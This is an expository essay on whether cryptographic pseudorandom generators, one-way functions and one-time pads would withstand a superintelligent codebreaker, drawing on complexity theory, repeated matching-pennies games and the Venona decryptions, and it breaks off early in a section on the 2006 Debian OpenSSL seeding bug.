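# Whether cryptographic pseudorandomness would withstand a superintelligent cryptanalyst

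## What a pseudorandom generator promises, and against whom

A pseudorandom generator is a deterministic procedure that stretches a short, truly random secret, the seed, into a longer sequence of bits that no efficient test can distinguish from coin flips. Computers use these generators when they need more random bits than they can easily collect, whether for encryption, making keys, simulations, or any choice that an opponent should not foresee. Only the seed is random. The rest follows from it by fixed rules, which cryptographers normally assume the opponent knows.

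So a pattern accounts for all of the output. Cryptographers' trust that nobody will find it rests on hardness assumptions, which are unproved claims that particular problems have no efficient algorithm. So far, secret choices made with a good generator have looked random to everyone who has tried to predict them. A superintelligence here means a reasoner far better at breaking codes than any person or present machine. Whether the choices would also look random to it depends on what the definition of a generator guarantees, and against which opponents.

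### The definition

Goldreich (2008), in *Pseudorandom Generators*, gives the standard version. A generator G takes a seed s of k bits and returns a string longer than k bits. It runs in polynomial time, meaning that some fixed power of k bounds the number of steps. Its opponent is a distinguisher D, an algorithm that reads a string and outputs 1 or 0. Sometimes the string is G(s) for a randomly chosen seed, and sometimes it is r, a string of real coin flips of the same length. The distinguisher's advantage is

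|Pr[D(G(s)) = 1] − Pr[D(r) = 1]|,

the gap between how often D outputs 1 in the two cases. An advantage of 0 means that D's verdict carries no information about where the string came from; an advantage near 1 means that D is almost always right. G counts as pseudorandom if, for every polynomial-time D and every polynomial p, the advantage falls below 1/p(k) once k is large enough. D may toss coins of its own, and it may run for much longer than G does.

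The word "every" makes this definition stricter than older practice, in which programmers ran a generator through a battery of standard statistical tests and accepted it if it passed. Passing those tests gives no assurance that the generator will pass others, and a malicious opponent will not keep to the standard ones. The old and popular linear congruential generator passes a variety of standard tests, yet Håstad, Impagliazzo and colleagues (1999), in *A Pseudorandom Generator from Any One-Way Function*, point to a polynomial-time test that its output fails.

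*Lecture 3* (Kalai, 2025) describes how two people who share a short key k can use a generator G to encrypt a long message. The sender computes G(k) and flips each message bit wherever G(k) has a 1, and the receiver undoes this with the same string. If G(k) were real coin flips, an eavesdropper would learn nothing. Any eavesdropping method that does learn something must therefore succeed with a different probability on G(k) than on coin flips, and anyone could turn it into a distinguisher against G. The scheme's secrecy depends entirely on how small that difference in probability is.

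An adversary can tell a generator's output from truly random bits exactly when it can predict the generator's next bit better than chance, although telling them apart may seem easier. This equivalence matters because a secret choice must be unpredictable. Manuel Blum and Silvio Micali, who introduced generators of this kind in 1982, worked from the unpredictability of the next bit. Andrew Yao gave the definition by distinguishers in the same year and proved the two equivalent. One direction is easy to prove, because anyone who can predict the next bit correctly noticeably more than half the time can test a string by predicting its bits and counting the correct predictions.

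For the other half, suppose that D has advantage ε against outputs of 1,000 bits. Let the i-th mixture be a string whose first i bits come from the generator and the rest from coin flips. Mixture 0 is all coin flips and mixture 1,000 is a true output, so the probability that D answers "generator" rises by ε from the first to the last, and by at least ε/1,000 between some pair of neighbours. Those neighbours differ in a single position, which holds a coin flip in one and the generator's bit in the other. A predictor for that bit can run D on the generator's earlier bits, a random guess for the bit itself and coin flips for the remainder. It keeps the guess if D answers "generator" and reverses it otherwise, and is right with probability at least 1/2 + ε/1,000. The loss of a factor of 1,000 is harmless in the theory, because a negligible advantage stays negligible when multiplied by a polynomial.

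### A test that always works, and what it costs

A generator that stretches a 128-bit seed to 1,000 bits of output can produce at most 2^128 of the 2^1000 possible strings, because there are only 2^128 seeds. A test can run the generator on every seed and accept a string if some seed produces it. This test accepts every output of the generator, but it accepts a truly random string with probability at most 2^128 / 2^1000 = 2^−872. Its advantage is therefore at least 1 − 2^−872, however the generator is designed.

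The amount of computation the test requires protects the generator. The test needs up to 2^128 runs, or about 3.4 × 10^38, which would take a machine trying a billion billion seeds every second about 11 trillion years. An unlimited predictor, the idealised opponent who knows the generator but not the seed and has no limit on computation, can complete the test. It can then forecast later bits by discarding every seed that disagrees with the bits already seen. A bounded reasoner, limited to a feasible number of steps and to the algorithms it knows, cannot complete the test.

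Whether a string is random in this sense therefore depends on who examines it. Goldreich contrasts this with two older theories. In Claude Shannon's, randomness is missing information, which a deterministic procedure cannot increase. In Andrey Kolmogorov's, a string is random if no program much shorter than the string prints it. A generator's output is never random by this definition, because the generator's code and the seed together make such a program. Levin concedes this in *One Way Functions and Pseudorandom Generators*, but observes that testing for it, for instance by exhaustively searching for the seed, takes an unrealistic amount of time.

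Goldreich explains the third, computational theory with a coin toss. Bob must guess how the coin will land. If he guesses before Alice flips it, he is right half the time. He does no better while the coin is in the air, although its motion already determines the result. If he has instruments that record the motion precisely but can't process the readings in time, he is still right only half the time. If the instruments are connected to a computer fast enough to solve the equations of motion, he may well do better. Bob has the same information in the last two cases, and only the processing differs. Someone looking at a generator's output is like Bob with readings he can't process in time, and the question about superintelligence is whether a better mind would help as the computer helps Bob.

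The definition of a pseudorandom generator covers all efficient algorithms, including those nobody has discovered. If a generator meets it, a superintelligence limited to a feasible number of steps cannot break the generator, because it would have to use an efficient algorithm and no efficient algorithm works. But nobody has proved that any generator meets the definition. The evidence is that capable people have looked for attacks and found none. This tells us only about known algorithms, whereas a superintelligence would look for unknown ones.

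### One-way functions

Cryptographers have replaced the assumption that pseudorandom generators exist with one that looks simpler, that one-way functions exist. A one-way function is easy to compute but infeasible to invert on typical inputs. Formally, if someone picks a random n-bit x and reveals f(x), every polynomial-time algorithm must fail to find an input that f maps to the same value, except with a probability smaller than 1/p(n) for every polynomial p. Multiplication is the usual candidate. Quanta Magazine's *Researchers Identify ‘Master Problem’ Underlying All Cryptography* gives the example of 6,547 × 7,079, which anyone can work out with patience, while recovering the factors from the product alone, 46,346,213, is harder. When the factors are primes with hundreds of digits, nobody knows an efficient way to recover them on an ordinary computer.

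Håstad, Russell Impagliazzo, Leonid Levin and Michael Luby proved that pseudorandom generators exist if and only if one-way functions exist. The proof that a generator gives a one-way function is short. Suppose G stretches a k-bit seed to 2k bits. Then G is itself one-way, because anyone who could invert it could distinguish its outputs from random strings by trying to find a seed for the given string and answering "generator" if the seed produces that string. Every output of G has a seed, but a random 2k-bit string has one with probability at most 2^−k.

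The other direction has to produce extra random-looking bits from a function that is merely hard to invert. It uses a hard-core bit, a single bit that is easy to compute from x but that no efficient method can guess from f(x) noticeably better than by tossing a coin. Goldreich and Levin, in *A Hard-Core Predicate for all One-Way Functions*, found one that works for every one-way function after a small modification. The modified function takes a second random string r and outputs it alongside f(x), and the hard-core bit is the parity of the bits of x that r selects. Any efficient way to guess that parity noticeably more than half the time would yield an efficient way to recover x.

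Now suppose that f is a permutation, so it shuffles the n-bit strings without merging any two. The input (x, r) has 2n bits, and the output, which consists of f(x), r and the parity bit, has 2n + 1. The first 2n output bits are perfectly random, because a permutation of a random string is random. The last bit is determined by the others, yet no efficient observer can do better than guess it. The generator therefore stretches its input by one bit. To produce a longer output, it sets the new bit aside, feeds the other 2n bits back in as the next input, and repeats. The chain argument above shows that any polynomial number of rounds is safe.

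The proof is much harder when f is not a permutation, because f may map many inputs to the same output and its outputs may be unevenly distributed. Håstad and colleagues run many independent copies of f in parallel and apply hash functions both to the outputs and to the part of the inputs that f loses. The hash functions condense uneven randomness into shorter, nearly uniform strings. This construction requires no special structure in f, so if every generator fails, then every function that is easy to compute is also easy to invert on typical inputs.

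For a long time, no natural problem was known to be hard exactly when one-way functions exist. An efficient factoring algorithm, for example, would not show whether the other candidate one-way functions were secure. Liu and Pass (2020) found such a problem in *On One-way Functions and Kolmogorov Complexity*. Let K^t(x) be the length of the shortest program that prints x within t steps, where t is a polynomial in the length of x. K^t can be computed by brute force, unlike Kolmogorov's original measure, which no program can compute for all strings. Liu and Pass proved that one-way functions exist if and only if K^t is mildly hard on average. This means that for some polynomial p, every efficient algorithm gets K^t wrong on at least a 1/p(n) fraction of all n-bit strings, for all large n.

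The proof that the hardness of K^t implies a one-way function uses a function that takes a number ℓ and a string, runs the first ℓ bits of the string as a program for t steps, and returns ℓ and the program's output. Someone who could invert this function could compute K^t(z), the length of the shortest program that prints z within t steps, by trying ℓ = 1, 2, 3 and so on until an inversion succeeds. The proof of the opposite direction uses the fact that a pseudorandom generator's output has a short, fast program and a random string almost never does, so an algorithm for K^t would distinguish the two.

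That second half is difficult because a generator's outputs are so rare among all strings (a 2^−872 fraction in the example above) that an algorithm could be wrong about every one of them and still be right on average. Liu and Pass solve this with a generator that stretches its seed only slightly and loses almost none of the seed's randomness. Its outputs make up a large enough fraction of all strings that an algorithm that is right on average can't be wrong about all of them.

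They also found that an efficient algorithm would break every one-way function if it did even slightly better than a trivial one that reports the length of x. Most strings have no description much shorter than themselves, so the trivial algorithm is nearly always within a few multiples of log n of the right answer. *Hardness Conjectures as Information Constraints*, a 2026 paper, stresses that the task concerns descriptions with a time limit, not randomness in Kolmogorov's sense, which sets no limit. The time-limited version is the right one for the present question, because an observer who asks whether a short, fast procedure produced a string of apparent coin flips is asking about K^t.

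### Which unproved claims a secret seed needs

Three unproved claims matter here, and each implies the one before it. The weakest is that P, the class of problems an algorithm can solve in polynomial time, differs from NP, the class whose solutions an algorithm can check in polynomial time. The second is that one-way functions exist. The third and strongest is that public-key encryption exists, which uses a public key and a matching private key to let strangers agree on a secret over an open line. Symmetric cryptography, whose users already share a secret key or seed, needs only the second claim.

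If P equalled NP, pseudorandom generators could not be secure, at least in theory. Andrews (2011) explains why in *Impagliazzo's Five Worlds*. Anyone can check a proposed input x to a candidate one-way function f by computing f(x), so finding x is an NP problem, and it would have a polynomial-time algorithm if P = NP. Nobody has proved the converse, so P might differ from NP even if no one-way function exists.

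Impagliazzo (1995), in *A Personal View of Average-Case Complexity*, sorted the possibilities into five worlds, each compatible with what mathematicians had proved.

| World | What holds there | Pseudorandom generators |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmica | P = NP, or something practically as good | none |
| Heuristica | NP problems have hard instances, but are easy on average | none |
| Pessiland | NP problems are hard on average, but there are no one-way functions | none |
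| Minicrypt | One-way functions exist, public-key encryption does not | exist |
| Cryptomania | Public-key encryption exists | exist |

Impagliazzo explains the differences between his five worlds through a schoolmaster, Professor Grouse, who wants to humiliate the young Gauss with problems that Grouse can answer and Gauss cannot. In Algorithmica this is impossible, because Gauss can use any method of checking an answer to find it. In Heuristica hard problems exist but are hard to find, so Grouse may need a week to think of one that occupies Gauss for more than a day. In Pessiland Grouse can easily produce problems that Gauss cannot solve, but he cannot solve them either. Minicrypt is the first world in which Grouse succeeds. He picks x, computes f(x) for a one-way function f, and asks Gauss to find x. In Cryptomania Grouse and a favourite pupil can talk openly in front of Gauss and still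 agree on a problem that they can solve and Gauss cannot.

Impagliazzo thought the real world was closest to Cryptomania, where public-key cryptography is possible. But he called public-key cryptography "fragile at best", because every secure scheme known in 1995 relied on variants of a few problems in number theory, and he saw no theoretical reason why those problems should be hard. A pseudorandom generator with a secret seed does not depend on public-key cryptography. If all public-key encryption were broken, we could still be in Minicrypt, where generators work as well as before.

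Heuristica and Pessiland are on the list because worst-case hardness differs from average-case hardness. A problem is hard in the worst case if every efficient algorithm fails on some inputs, however rare. Cryptography also requires that a user can draw a random instance, be nearly sure that it is hard, and know its solution. NP-completeness puts a problem among the hardest in NP, but it is evidence only of worst-case hardness. Liu and Pass give the example of deciding whether any assignment satisfies a logical formula of a standard type (3SAT). The problem is NP-complete in general, but for random formulas with n variables and 1,000n clauses, an algorithm that always answers "no" is right on nearly every instance.

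Nobody has found a way to turn worst-case hardness into one-way functions, but it is now clearer what that would take. *One-Way Functions and Polynomial Time Dimension*, a 2024 paper, describes Shuichi Hirahara's result that if NP is hard in the worst case, one-way functions exist exactly when approximating a certain distributional form of Kolmogorov complexity is NP-hard. A proof of that NP-hardness would rule out Heuristica and Pessiland. A superintelligence might find such a proof, which would strengthen the case for relying on secret seeds, or it might find that we live in Algorithmica, Heuristica or Pessiland, where one-way functions do not exist.

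### What the theorems leave open at 128 bits

All the results so far are asymptotic. They describe how the computation required grows with input size, and may imply nothing about the sizes in use. Impagliazzo openly set this issue aside, giving the example of an algorithm that solves satisfiability in n^100 steps. Such an algorithm would prove P = NP and place us in Algorithmica, but at n = 128 it would need 2^700 steps, far more than the 2^128 needed to try every seed. According to Quanta Magazine's account of Liu and Pass, all candidate one-way functions would become instantly breakable in practice if K^t turned out to be easy to compute. The theorem does not go that far, because it is also asymptotic.

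The mismatch can also work against the defender. Håstad and his colleagues measure an attack by its running time divided by its probability of success, and list three levels of security in rising order: n^10, 2 to the power (log n)^2, and 2 to the power √n. This order holds only when n exceeds 65,536. At n = 128 the levels are 2^70, 2^49 and roughly 2^11, so the asymptotically strongest guarantee is the weakest, and a laptop would break it instantly.

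The equivalence theorem has a gap of this sort. According to Holenstein's *Pseudorandom Generators from One-Way Functions*, the original construction turns a one-way function on n bits into a generator whose seed has on the order of n^8 bits. For n = 128 that is 2^56 bits, or about 9 petabytes of true randomness, ignoring the constant factor. A generator with a seed of reasonable size therefore inherits only the security of the function at a tiny input length. Håstad and colleagues note that functions with more regular structure, which include almost all the conjectured one-way functions, allow a much tighter conversion. Haitner, Reingold and Vadhan later gave a simpler construction with better parameters for the general case in *Efficiency Improvements in Constructing Pseudorandom Generators from One-Way Functions*.

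Generators in daily use, such as those that programmers build from the AES cipher, do not use these constructions. Their security rests on a direct conjecture about one function at one size, so a particular 128-bit generator could be weak even if one-way functions exist. The asymptotic definition does not apply to them, because an exhaustive search takes a fixed number of steps when the seed length is fixed. Cryptographers instead judge them by concrete security, which is the estimated number of operations that the best known attack needs at the sizes in use. Users want this figure, but it can only fall as people find better attacks, and no theorem gives a lower bound for it.

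### Four advantages a superintelligent cryptanalyst might have

A superintelligence might have more computation than today's attackers, better algorithms, different hardware, or more skill at finding faults in real systems. Each of these threats needs a different defence, and the cases that follow cover them one by one.

More computation is the easiest advantage to account for. A machine a billion times faster than the imaginary one above would still need about 11,000 years to try every 128-bit seed, because a billionfold speedup offsets only about 30 bits of seed length. Lengthening the seed from 128 to 256 bits adds little work for the user but multiplies the search by 2^128, more than any plausible growth in computing power could offset.

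Better algorithms are the serious worry. A longer seed helps only if the new attack's running time still grows steeply with seed length, and nobody can bound in advance what a better mathematician might discover. Past human judgments about this are not encouraging. Lewis Carroll declared the Vigenère cipher unbreakable in 1868, five years after Friedrich Kasiski published a way to break it, according to Quanta Magazine. In 1995 Impagliazzo wrote that people believed factoring was hard because they had found no good method in twenty years of intense research, but he added that the methods had improved vastly over those years. Still, some generator may satisfy the definition, in which case the superintelligence has no efficient attack to find.

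Which computations count as efficient depends on the hardware. The standard definition refers to algorithms for ordinary computers that can toss coins, but a quantum computer can efficiently do some things that nobody knows how to do efficiently on those machines. The main example is Peter Shor's quantum algorithm for factoring, which inverts a function that, as far as anyone knows, is one-way for ordinary computers. The algorithm does not provide a general way to invert functions, so whether a given generator remains secure against a quantum computer depends on the problem it is based on.

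Faults in real systems lie outside the mathematics. The definition assumes that the seed is uniformly random and stays secret, and that the opponent sees only the output. If a careless program draws its 128-bit seed from just 2^32 possible values, an ordinary computer can try all 4.3 billion or so, even if the generator meets every standard in this section. Such an attack breaks no hardness assumption and doesn't require superintelligence, though an attacker that could read other people's code tirelessly would be good at it.

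## Matching pennies against an opponent with unlimited computing power

Matching pennies is one of the simplest games in which a secret random choice protects the person who makes it. In each round, a player picks heads or tails and an opponent tries to guess which. The opponent takes one point from the player for a correct guess and gives the player one for a wrong guess, so the game is zero-sum. A convoy choosing between two roads is in much the same position when an enemy must guess which one to ambush.

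A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each side, from which neither side can profit by changing its own. Matching pennies has no equilibrium in fixed choices, since a player who always picked heads would lose every round to an opponent who always named heads. In the only equilibrium, both sides flip fair coins. To see why this protects the player, let the player pick heads with probability p and the opponent name heads with probability q. The opponent is right with probability

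pq + (1 − p)(1 − q).

If p = 1/2, the opponent's chance of winning is 1/2 for every q. The opponent's intelligence can only affect q, so it makes no difference to the result. A player who chooses heads with probability p = 0.6 loses 60% of the rounds to an opponent who always names heads.

If the player flips a fresh coin each time, the same calculation applies to every round, because past flips carry no information about the next one. Over 10,000 rounds, any opponent can expect to be right 5,000 times, and luck will rarely move the score by more than 150. This holds even for a superintelligence, as long as it has no way of seeing the coin. Playing this way requires 10,000 truly random bits.

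### Eliminating seeds

Suppose the player has only 256 truly random bits and uses a generator to stretch this seed into 10,000 moves. An unlimited predictor knows the generator, so it can list all 2^256 seeds and the moves each would produce. One of these seeds is the player's. Before each round, the predictor counts how many of the remaining seeds give heads next and how many give tails, and guesses the more common side. After the round, it eliminates the seeds that would have produced a different move.

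Each time the predictor is wrong, it strikes out at least half of the remaining lines, so after m mistakes at most 2^(256−m) are left. The predictor never strikes out the true line, so at least one line always remains and m cannot exceed 256. It therefore guesses at least 9,744 of the 10,000 rounds correctly, whatever the generator and seed. The limit of 256 mistakes would be the same in a game of a million rounds. The argument also works if the player's moves depend on the opponent's earlier guesses, since the predictor can work out what moves each seed would have produced in response.

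Budinich and Fortnow (2011), in *Repeated Matching Pennies with Limited Randomness*, analysed this strategy and showed that on average it does better still. Suppose that a share p of the surviving seeds favours the majority side. The predictor errs with probability 1 − p, and the player's move reveals on average

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits of information about the seed. For p between 1/2 and 1, H(p) is at least 2(1 − p), so each expected mistake costs the player at least two bits of secrecy. The seed holds only 256 bits, which puts the expected number of mistakes at 128 or fewer. In general, if the player has fewer than n(1 − γ) random bits for n rounds, the opponent can secure an average payoff of at least γ per round. In the example γ is 0.9744, which corresponds to 9,872 correct guesses and 128 errors.

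If the generator's output looks random, the predictor makes nearly all its mistakes early. A wrong seed matches the first t moves with probability about 2^−t, so after 266 rounds the chance that any wrong seed still fits is about one in a thousand. Once no wrong seed fits, the predictor has identified the seed and makes no more mistakes.

The player gains nothing by using a generator against this opponent. If the player instead used the 256 bits as coin flips in the first 256 rounds and then played heads 9,744 times in a row, the opponent would also make 128 errors on average.

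Carrying out the strategy directly takes about 10^77 runs of the generator. The imaginary machine from the previous section, which tries a billion billion seeds every second, would need more than 10^51 years. Budinich and Fortnow point out that finding the exact majority requires counting a problem's solutions, which is at least as hard as deciding whether any exist. No efficient method is known for this counting, so a reasoner with limited computing power would need a different way to attack the generator.

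If the generator is sound, there is no feasible way to predict its moves, since anyone who could predict them could also tell its output from coin flips. If no feasible test has an advantage above ε, a bounded reasoner guesses each round correctly with probability at most 1/2 + ε, and can expect at most 5,000 + 10,000ε correct guesses in 10,000 rounds. With ε = 2^−40, the expected excess over 5,000 is less than a hundred-millionth of a round. The same argument rules out unusually high scores, because "the strategy scores at least 5,300" is itself a test, which true coin flips would pass about once in a billion games.

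| How the player chooses 10,000 moves | True random bits | Unlimited predictor's expected score | Bounded reasoner's expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fresh coin flip each round | 10,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| 256 flips, then always heads | 256 | 9,872 | 9,872 |
| A sound generator with a 256-bit seed | 256 | at least 9,872 | about 5,000 |

All of the generator's benefit is in the last column of the table, and that benefit depends on the unproved assumption that the generator is sound.

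### How much randomness an equilibrium needs

Budinich and Fortnow used the elimination strategy to calculate exactly how much randomness the game requires. They call a pair of strategies a γ-Nash equilibrium if neither player can raise their average payoff per round by more than γ by switching strategies. When both players have unlimited computing power, n rounds of matching pennies have a γ-Nash equilibrium if and only if both players have n(1 − γ) random bits. An exact equilibrium, with γ = 0, therefore requires n bits for each player. With 256 bits each over 10,000 rounds, the smallest γ the players can reach is 0.9744, which is very far from an exact equilibrium on a scale where winning every round is worth 1.

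*When Can Limited Randomness Be Used in Repeated Games?* (Hubáček, Naor and Ullman, 2015) extended the count to other games. It measures randomness by Shannon entropy, so a fair coin flip has one bit and a flip that lands heads with probability p has H(p) bits. Its theorem for unlimited players covers games in which every Nash equilibrium of a single round gives each player exactly the minmax payoff, the lowest payoff the others can force on that player. All two-player zero-sum games meet this condition. Under the theorem, if a player's strategy has entropy of at least β in every equilibrium of one round, it has entropy of at least nβ in every equilibrium of n rounds.

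In rock-paper-scissors, β is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits, so 10,000 rounds require about 15,850 bits. Other games can require much less than one bit per round. If a zero-sum game's only equilibrium has the player take some action with probability 1/100, β is about 0.081 and 10,000 rounds require about 808 bits.

In every two-player zero-sum game that requires randomness, a player whose entropy falls a fixed proportion short of what perfect play needs gives the opponent an advantage in the average round. Let v be the value of the game, which is the payoff the opponent can secure in one round against perfect play, and let β be the smallest entropy of any strategy that holds the opponent to v. Hubáček and colleagues show that if the player's entropy over n rounds is (1 − ε)βn, where 0 < ε ≤ 1, the opponent has a deterministic strategy that averages at least v + c per round. The constant c is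 positive and depends on the game and ε, but not on n.

The requirement can disappear when the players' interests are not strictly opposed. If every player has a one-round equilibrium that gives that player strictly more than the minmax payoff, and some mix of outcomes gives everyone at least the minmax payoff, then every sufficiently long repetition of the game has an equilibrium in which the amount of randomness used does not grow with the number of rounds. In one example from Hubáček and colleagues, both players earn 3 points a round by cooperating. A player who cheats gains 3 extra points once, but the other player then punishes the cheat for the rest of the game. The players cooperate openly until the last round, in which each flips a single coin. The threat of punishment can replace secrecy here because a cheat would lose the gains from cooperation, which do not exist in a zero-sum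 game.

These results all assume opponents with unlimited computing power. For players who must run in polynomial time, Budinich and Fortnow prove that the need for long random strings depends on whether one-way functions exist, which is equivalent to whether pseudorandom generators exist. If one-way functions exist, then for any δ > 0 and k > 0, and all large enough n, the n-round game has an equilibrium, accurate to within n^−k, in which each player uses only n^δ random bits. If they do not exist, such equilibria are not available for every δ. For n = 10,000 and δ = 0.6, n^δ is about 251 bits, close to the 256 in the example, but the theorem is asymptotic and may not hold at that size.

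Hubáček and colleagues proved a version of the second half for two-player zero-sum games in which no player has a weakly dominant pure strategy, meaning a single fixed choice that is never worse than the alternatives. Their result assumes that there are no almost one-way functions, which are functions that every efficient algorithm fails to invert at infinitely many input lengths, though perhaps not at all large ones. Under that assumption, if a polynomial-size circuit can carry out a strategy and the number of random bits it uses is a vanishing fraction of n as n grows, some polynomial-time opponent averages at least v + δ(n) against it. Here δ(n) is noticeable, meaning at least 1/n^c for some constant c and all large n. For matching pennies, it is enough to assume that one-way functions do not exist, and an opponent can then exploit a player who has even one random bit fewer than n.

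In the proof for general zero-sum games, the opponent starts by playing its equilibrium strategy, which loses nothing on average, while it runs a learning algorithm by Moni Naor and Guy Rothblum on the player's moves. After a number of rounds proportional to the length of the seed, the algorithm can predict the next move almost as well as someone who knows the seed. The opponent acts on that prediction once, then returns to its equilibrium strategy.

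This guarantee is far weaker than what the unlimited predictor achieves. A good guess in one of n rounds raises the average payoff by only a constant divided by n. Hubáček and colleagues leave open whether an efficient opponent could always gain a constant amount per round, even in matching pennies. Budinich and Fortnow's proof gives the opponent an edge in every round, but Yao's theorem, on which it relies, provides an edge only in some round. So if someone proved that one-way functions do not exist, a player with a short seed would lose the guarantee of an even game, but these theorems would not show that an efficient opponent could guess 9,744 rounds out of 10,000.

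Two further results of Budinich and Fortnow show how much the outcome depends on the rules of the game. If one player may compute for longer than the other, then under an additional hardness assumption that player needs only about log n random bits, because its generator has to fool only opponents with a fixed smaller budget. This would help little against a superintelligence, which would presumably have the larger budget. The other result concerns endless games in which later rounds count for less, and it needs no hardness assumption. If the first round is worth one point and each later round is worth 1% less than the one before, a player who flips 917 coins and then plays a fixed pattern loses less than 0.01 points in total to an unlimited predictor, because the rounds after the coin flips are together worth less than that.

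### Protection without hardness assumptions

Fresh coin flips give information-theoretic security, which holds against a predictor with unlimited computing power because nothing it sees carries information about the next flip. Encryption can have the same property. In *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949), Shannon called a system perfectly secret if intercepting an encrypted message does not change the probabilities the enemy assigns to the possible messages. He assumed that the enemy knows the system and has unlimited time, and he compared this with the assumption in game theory that the opponent "finds out" one's strategy.

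The one-time pad achieves perfect secrecy. It works like encryption with a generator, but replaces the generator's output with a shared key of true coin flips as long as the message. Suppose the enemy intercepts 0110. Each of the 16 possible four-bit messages would have produced this string under exactly one of the 16 equally likely keys, so the enemy learns nothing about which message was sent, however intelligent it is.

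Shannon also proved that no system can do this with fewer keys than messages. Every message must be able to produce any encrypted string the enemy might intercept, because otherwise the enemy could rule that message out. Two different messages cannot produce the same string under the same key, because the receiver could not tell which one was sent, so there must be at least as many keys as messages. A message that could be any string of 10,000 bits therefore needs a key of at least 10,000 bits, the same number that 10,000 rounds of matching pennies require. Some of an ordinary text is predictable from the rest, so the sender can use a shorter key by compressing the text first, but even ideally compressed text needs one bit of key for each bit of message.

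A seed shorter than the output can still give perfect protection if the opponent sees only a small part of that output. Values are k-wise independent if any k of them are uniformly random and independent of each other, even though the whole collection is not. One construction uses a field with 2^16 elements, which is a finite number system where one can add, subtract, multiply and divide, and where a string of 16 bits represents each number. The player draws 20 random coefficients a₀, ..., a₁₉ at a cost of 320 random bits, and computes

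f(x) = a₀ + a₁x + a₂x² + ... + a₁₉x¹⁹

at each of the 65,536 possible values of x. This gives 65,536 outputs of 16 bits each, more than a million bits in all.

For any 20 positions and any 20 values, exactly one polynomial of this form takes those values at those positions. The 2^320 possible choices of coefficients therefore correspond one to one with the 2^320 possible sets of values at those positions, and every set is equally likely. Someone who uses the outputs to choose among 65,536 options can make 20 choices while a predictor with unlimited computing power watches, and each choice will be perfectly random given the others. The protection ends there, because 20 observed values at known positions determine all 20 coefficients and therefore the other 65,516 values.

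A laptop can find those coefficients instantly by solving 20 linear equations. A secure generator with a 320-bit seed would keep looking random to a bounded reasoner for millions of bits, but nobody can prove that the generator is secure. The player can get both kinds of protection by drawing an independent seed for each method and XORing the two outputs. The first 20 choices are then perfectly random even if the generator is insecure, and later choices are as safe as the generator.

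### Exposure and seed length

The same accounting applies to the elimination strategy, the pad and the polynomial. Seeing t bits of output reduces an unlimited predictor's uncertainty about the seed by at most t bits on average. A predictor that has seen much less output than the seed's length therefore cannot know the whole seed. Once it has seen somewhat more than the seed's length, it can work out the seed of a typical generator and predict the rest of the output. What it can learn depends on how much output is exposed relative to the seed's length, and making the generator more complicated does not help.

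Low exposure is necessary but not sufficient for safety against such an opponent. A badly designed generator might output one bit of its seed a thousand times before moving on to the next. The opponent could predict it from the second round, even though 255 bits of the seed were still secret. The pad and the polynomial guarantee that the remaining uncertainty is about the values the opponent has not yet seen. No one has proved this for the generators in daily use, even for their first few outputs.

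The count covers only the information that reaches the opponent, which may be less than the output. Shannon worked this out for ciphers as the unicity distance, the length of intercepted text at which usually only one solution remains. It is roughly H(K)/D, where H(K) is the entropy of the key and D is the redundancy of the language per letter. Encrypted English reveals information about the key only because most strings of letters are not English, so it takes more than one letter of text to determine one letter's worth of key. For a cipher that replaces each letter of the alphabet with another, Shannon put the distance at about 30 letters. (He took the base-10 logarithm of 26! as about 20, but it is nearly 27, which makes the distance 38 letters.) In matching pennies the opponent sees each move directly, so about 256 rounds are enough to determine a 256-bit seed.

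Someone who makes a few important choices in secret can therefore be safe from any intelligence with very little effort. Twenty choices between two options take 20 coin flips. Even the 10,000 moves in the example take only 1,250 bytes of random data, and the player does not have to share them with anyone. The effort becomes serious when there are billions of choices or messages, or when a distant partner needs the same secret.

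### What long secrets cost in practice

Shannon saw the main drawback of perfect secrecy as the amount of key that users have to send each other, which equals the amount of message they want to protect. He recommended it for correspondence between the highest levels of command, and for cases with few possible messages, such as a plain yes or no. The users must also produce all that key at random and never use any of it twice. If they encrypt two messages m₁ and m₂ with the same key k, the enemy can subtract one encrypted message from the other:

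(m₁ + k) − (m₂ + k) = m₁ − m₂.

The key cancels out, leaving the enemy with a combination of two meaningful texts, which it may be able to separate using what it knows about the language. The users have revealed twice as much encrypted text as they had key.

The Soviet Union made this mistake during the Second World War. Its diplomats and spies turned their words into numbers with a codebook, then added random numbers from the pages of a one-time pad. As the German army advanced on Moscow, the manufacturer under pressure to supply pads to the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, produced about 35,000 duplicate pages, according to Cryptologic Almanac's *VENONA*. It sent the duplicates to users far apart to reduce the danger. Hatch (2022) notes in *Venona* that this kept the users from noticing the duplication.

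American codebreakers at Arlington Hall, the US Army's centre in Virginia, began to study the traffic in February 1943. That October, Richard Hallock's team found signs that the Soviets had used some key twice. In November 1944 Genevieve Feinstein worked out that the messages contained unencrypted groups of digits from the pad, so two messages with the same group in the same position had used the same page. The codebreakers then knew which pairs to compare, but two uses of a page did not guarantee a solution. Cryptologic Almanac reports that experts had thought such pairs impossible to exploit, and Arlington Hall had to invent new techniques. After removing the random numbers, the codebreakers still had to reconstruct a codebook they had never seen. Meredith Gardner did so by analysis, and in December 1946 he read a message from two years earlier that listed the leading scientists of the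 American atomic bomb project.

The codebreakers' success rose with the amount of reuse. According to NSA's *Venona Story* (2019), a history of the project, analysts could read 49% of the KGB's New York-to-Moscow messages from 1944 and 15% of those from 1943, but only 1.8% of those from 1942, when the Soviets had duplicated very few pages. The codebooks also mattered, since the 1942 and 1943 messages used an older, more difficult one.

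The project, known as Venona, continued until October 1980 and produced about 3,000 translations, many of them incomplete. NSA marked some missing passages "unrecovered", meaning that they could in principle be solved but the analysts did not have enough text. It marked others "unrecoverable" because they were encrypted with key pages that the Soviets had used only once, which no cryptanalyst could ever solve. If the numbers on those pages were truly random, a superintelligence with the same intercepts could not solve these passages either, except where it could guess the words from other evidence.

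## Generators that failed through their seeds or their design

The Soviet one-time pads failed because a factory printed some pages twice, although the cipher itself was perfectly secure. Similarly, an opponent may be able to predict a generator's output without solving any hard problem if the seed is not truly random or if the opponent knows a hidden weakness in the design. On one view, a superintelligence would rarely need to attack the mathematics because it could find a way around it.

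### A missing line in Debian

OpenSSL is a library of cryptographic code that many web servers use to make their keys. Debian, a volunteer project that distributes a version of the Linux operating system, ships OpenSSL with small changes of its own. In September 2006 a Debian maintainer changed the code to silence Valgrind, a tool that warns when a program reads memory it has not written to. The change stopped the warnings but also removed the code that mixed the seed into OpenSSL's generator.

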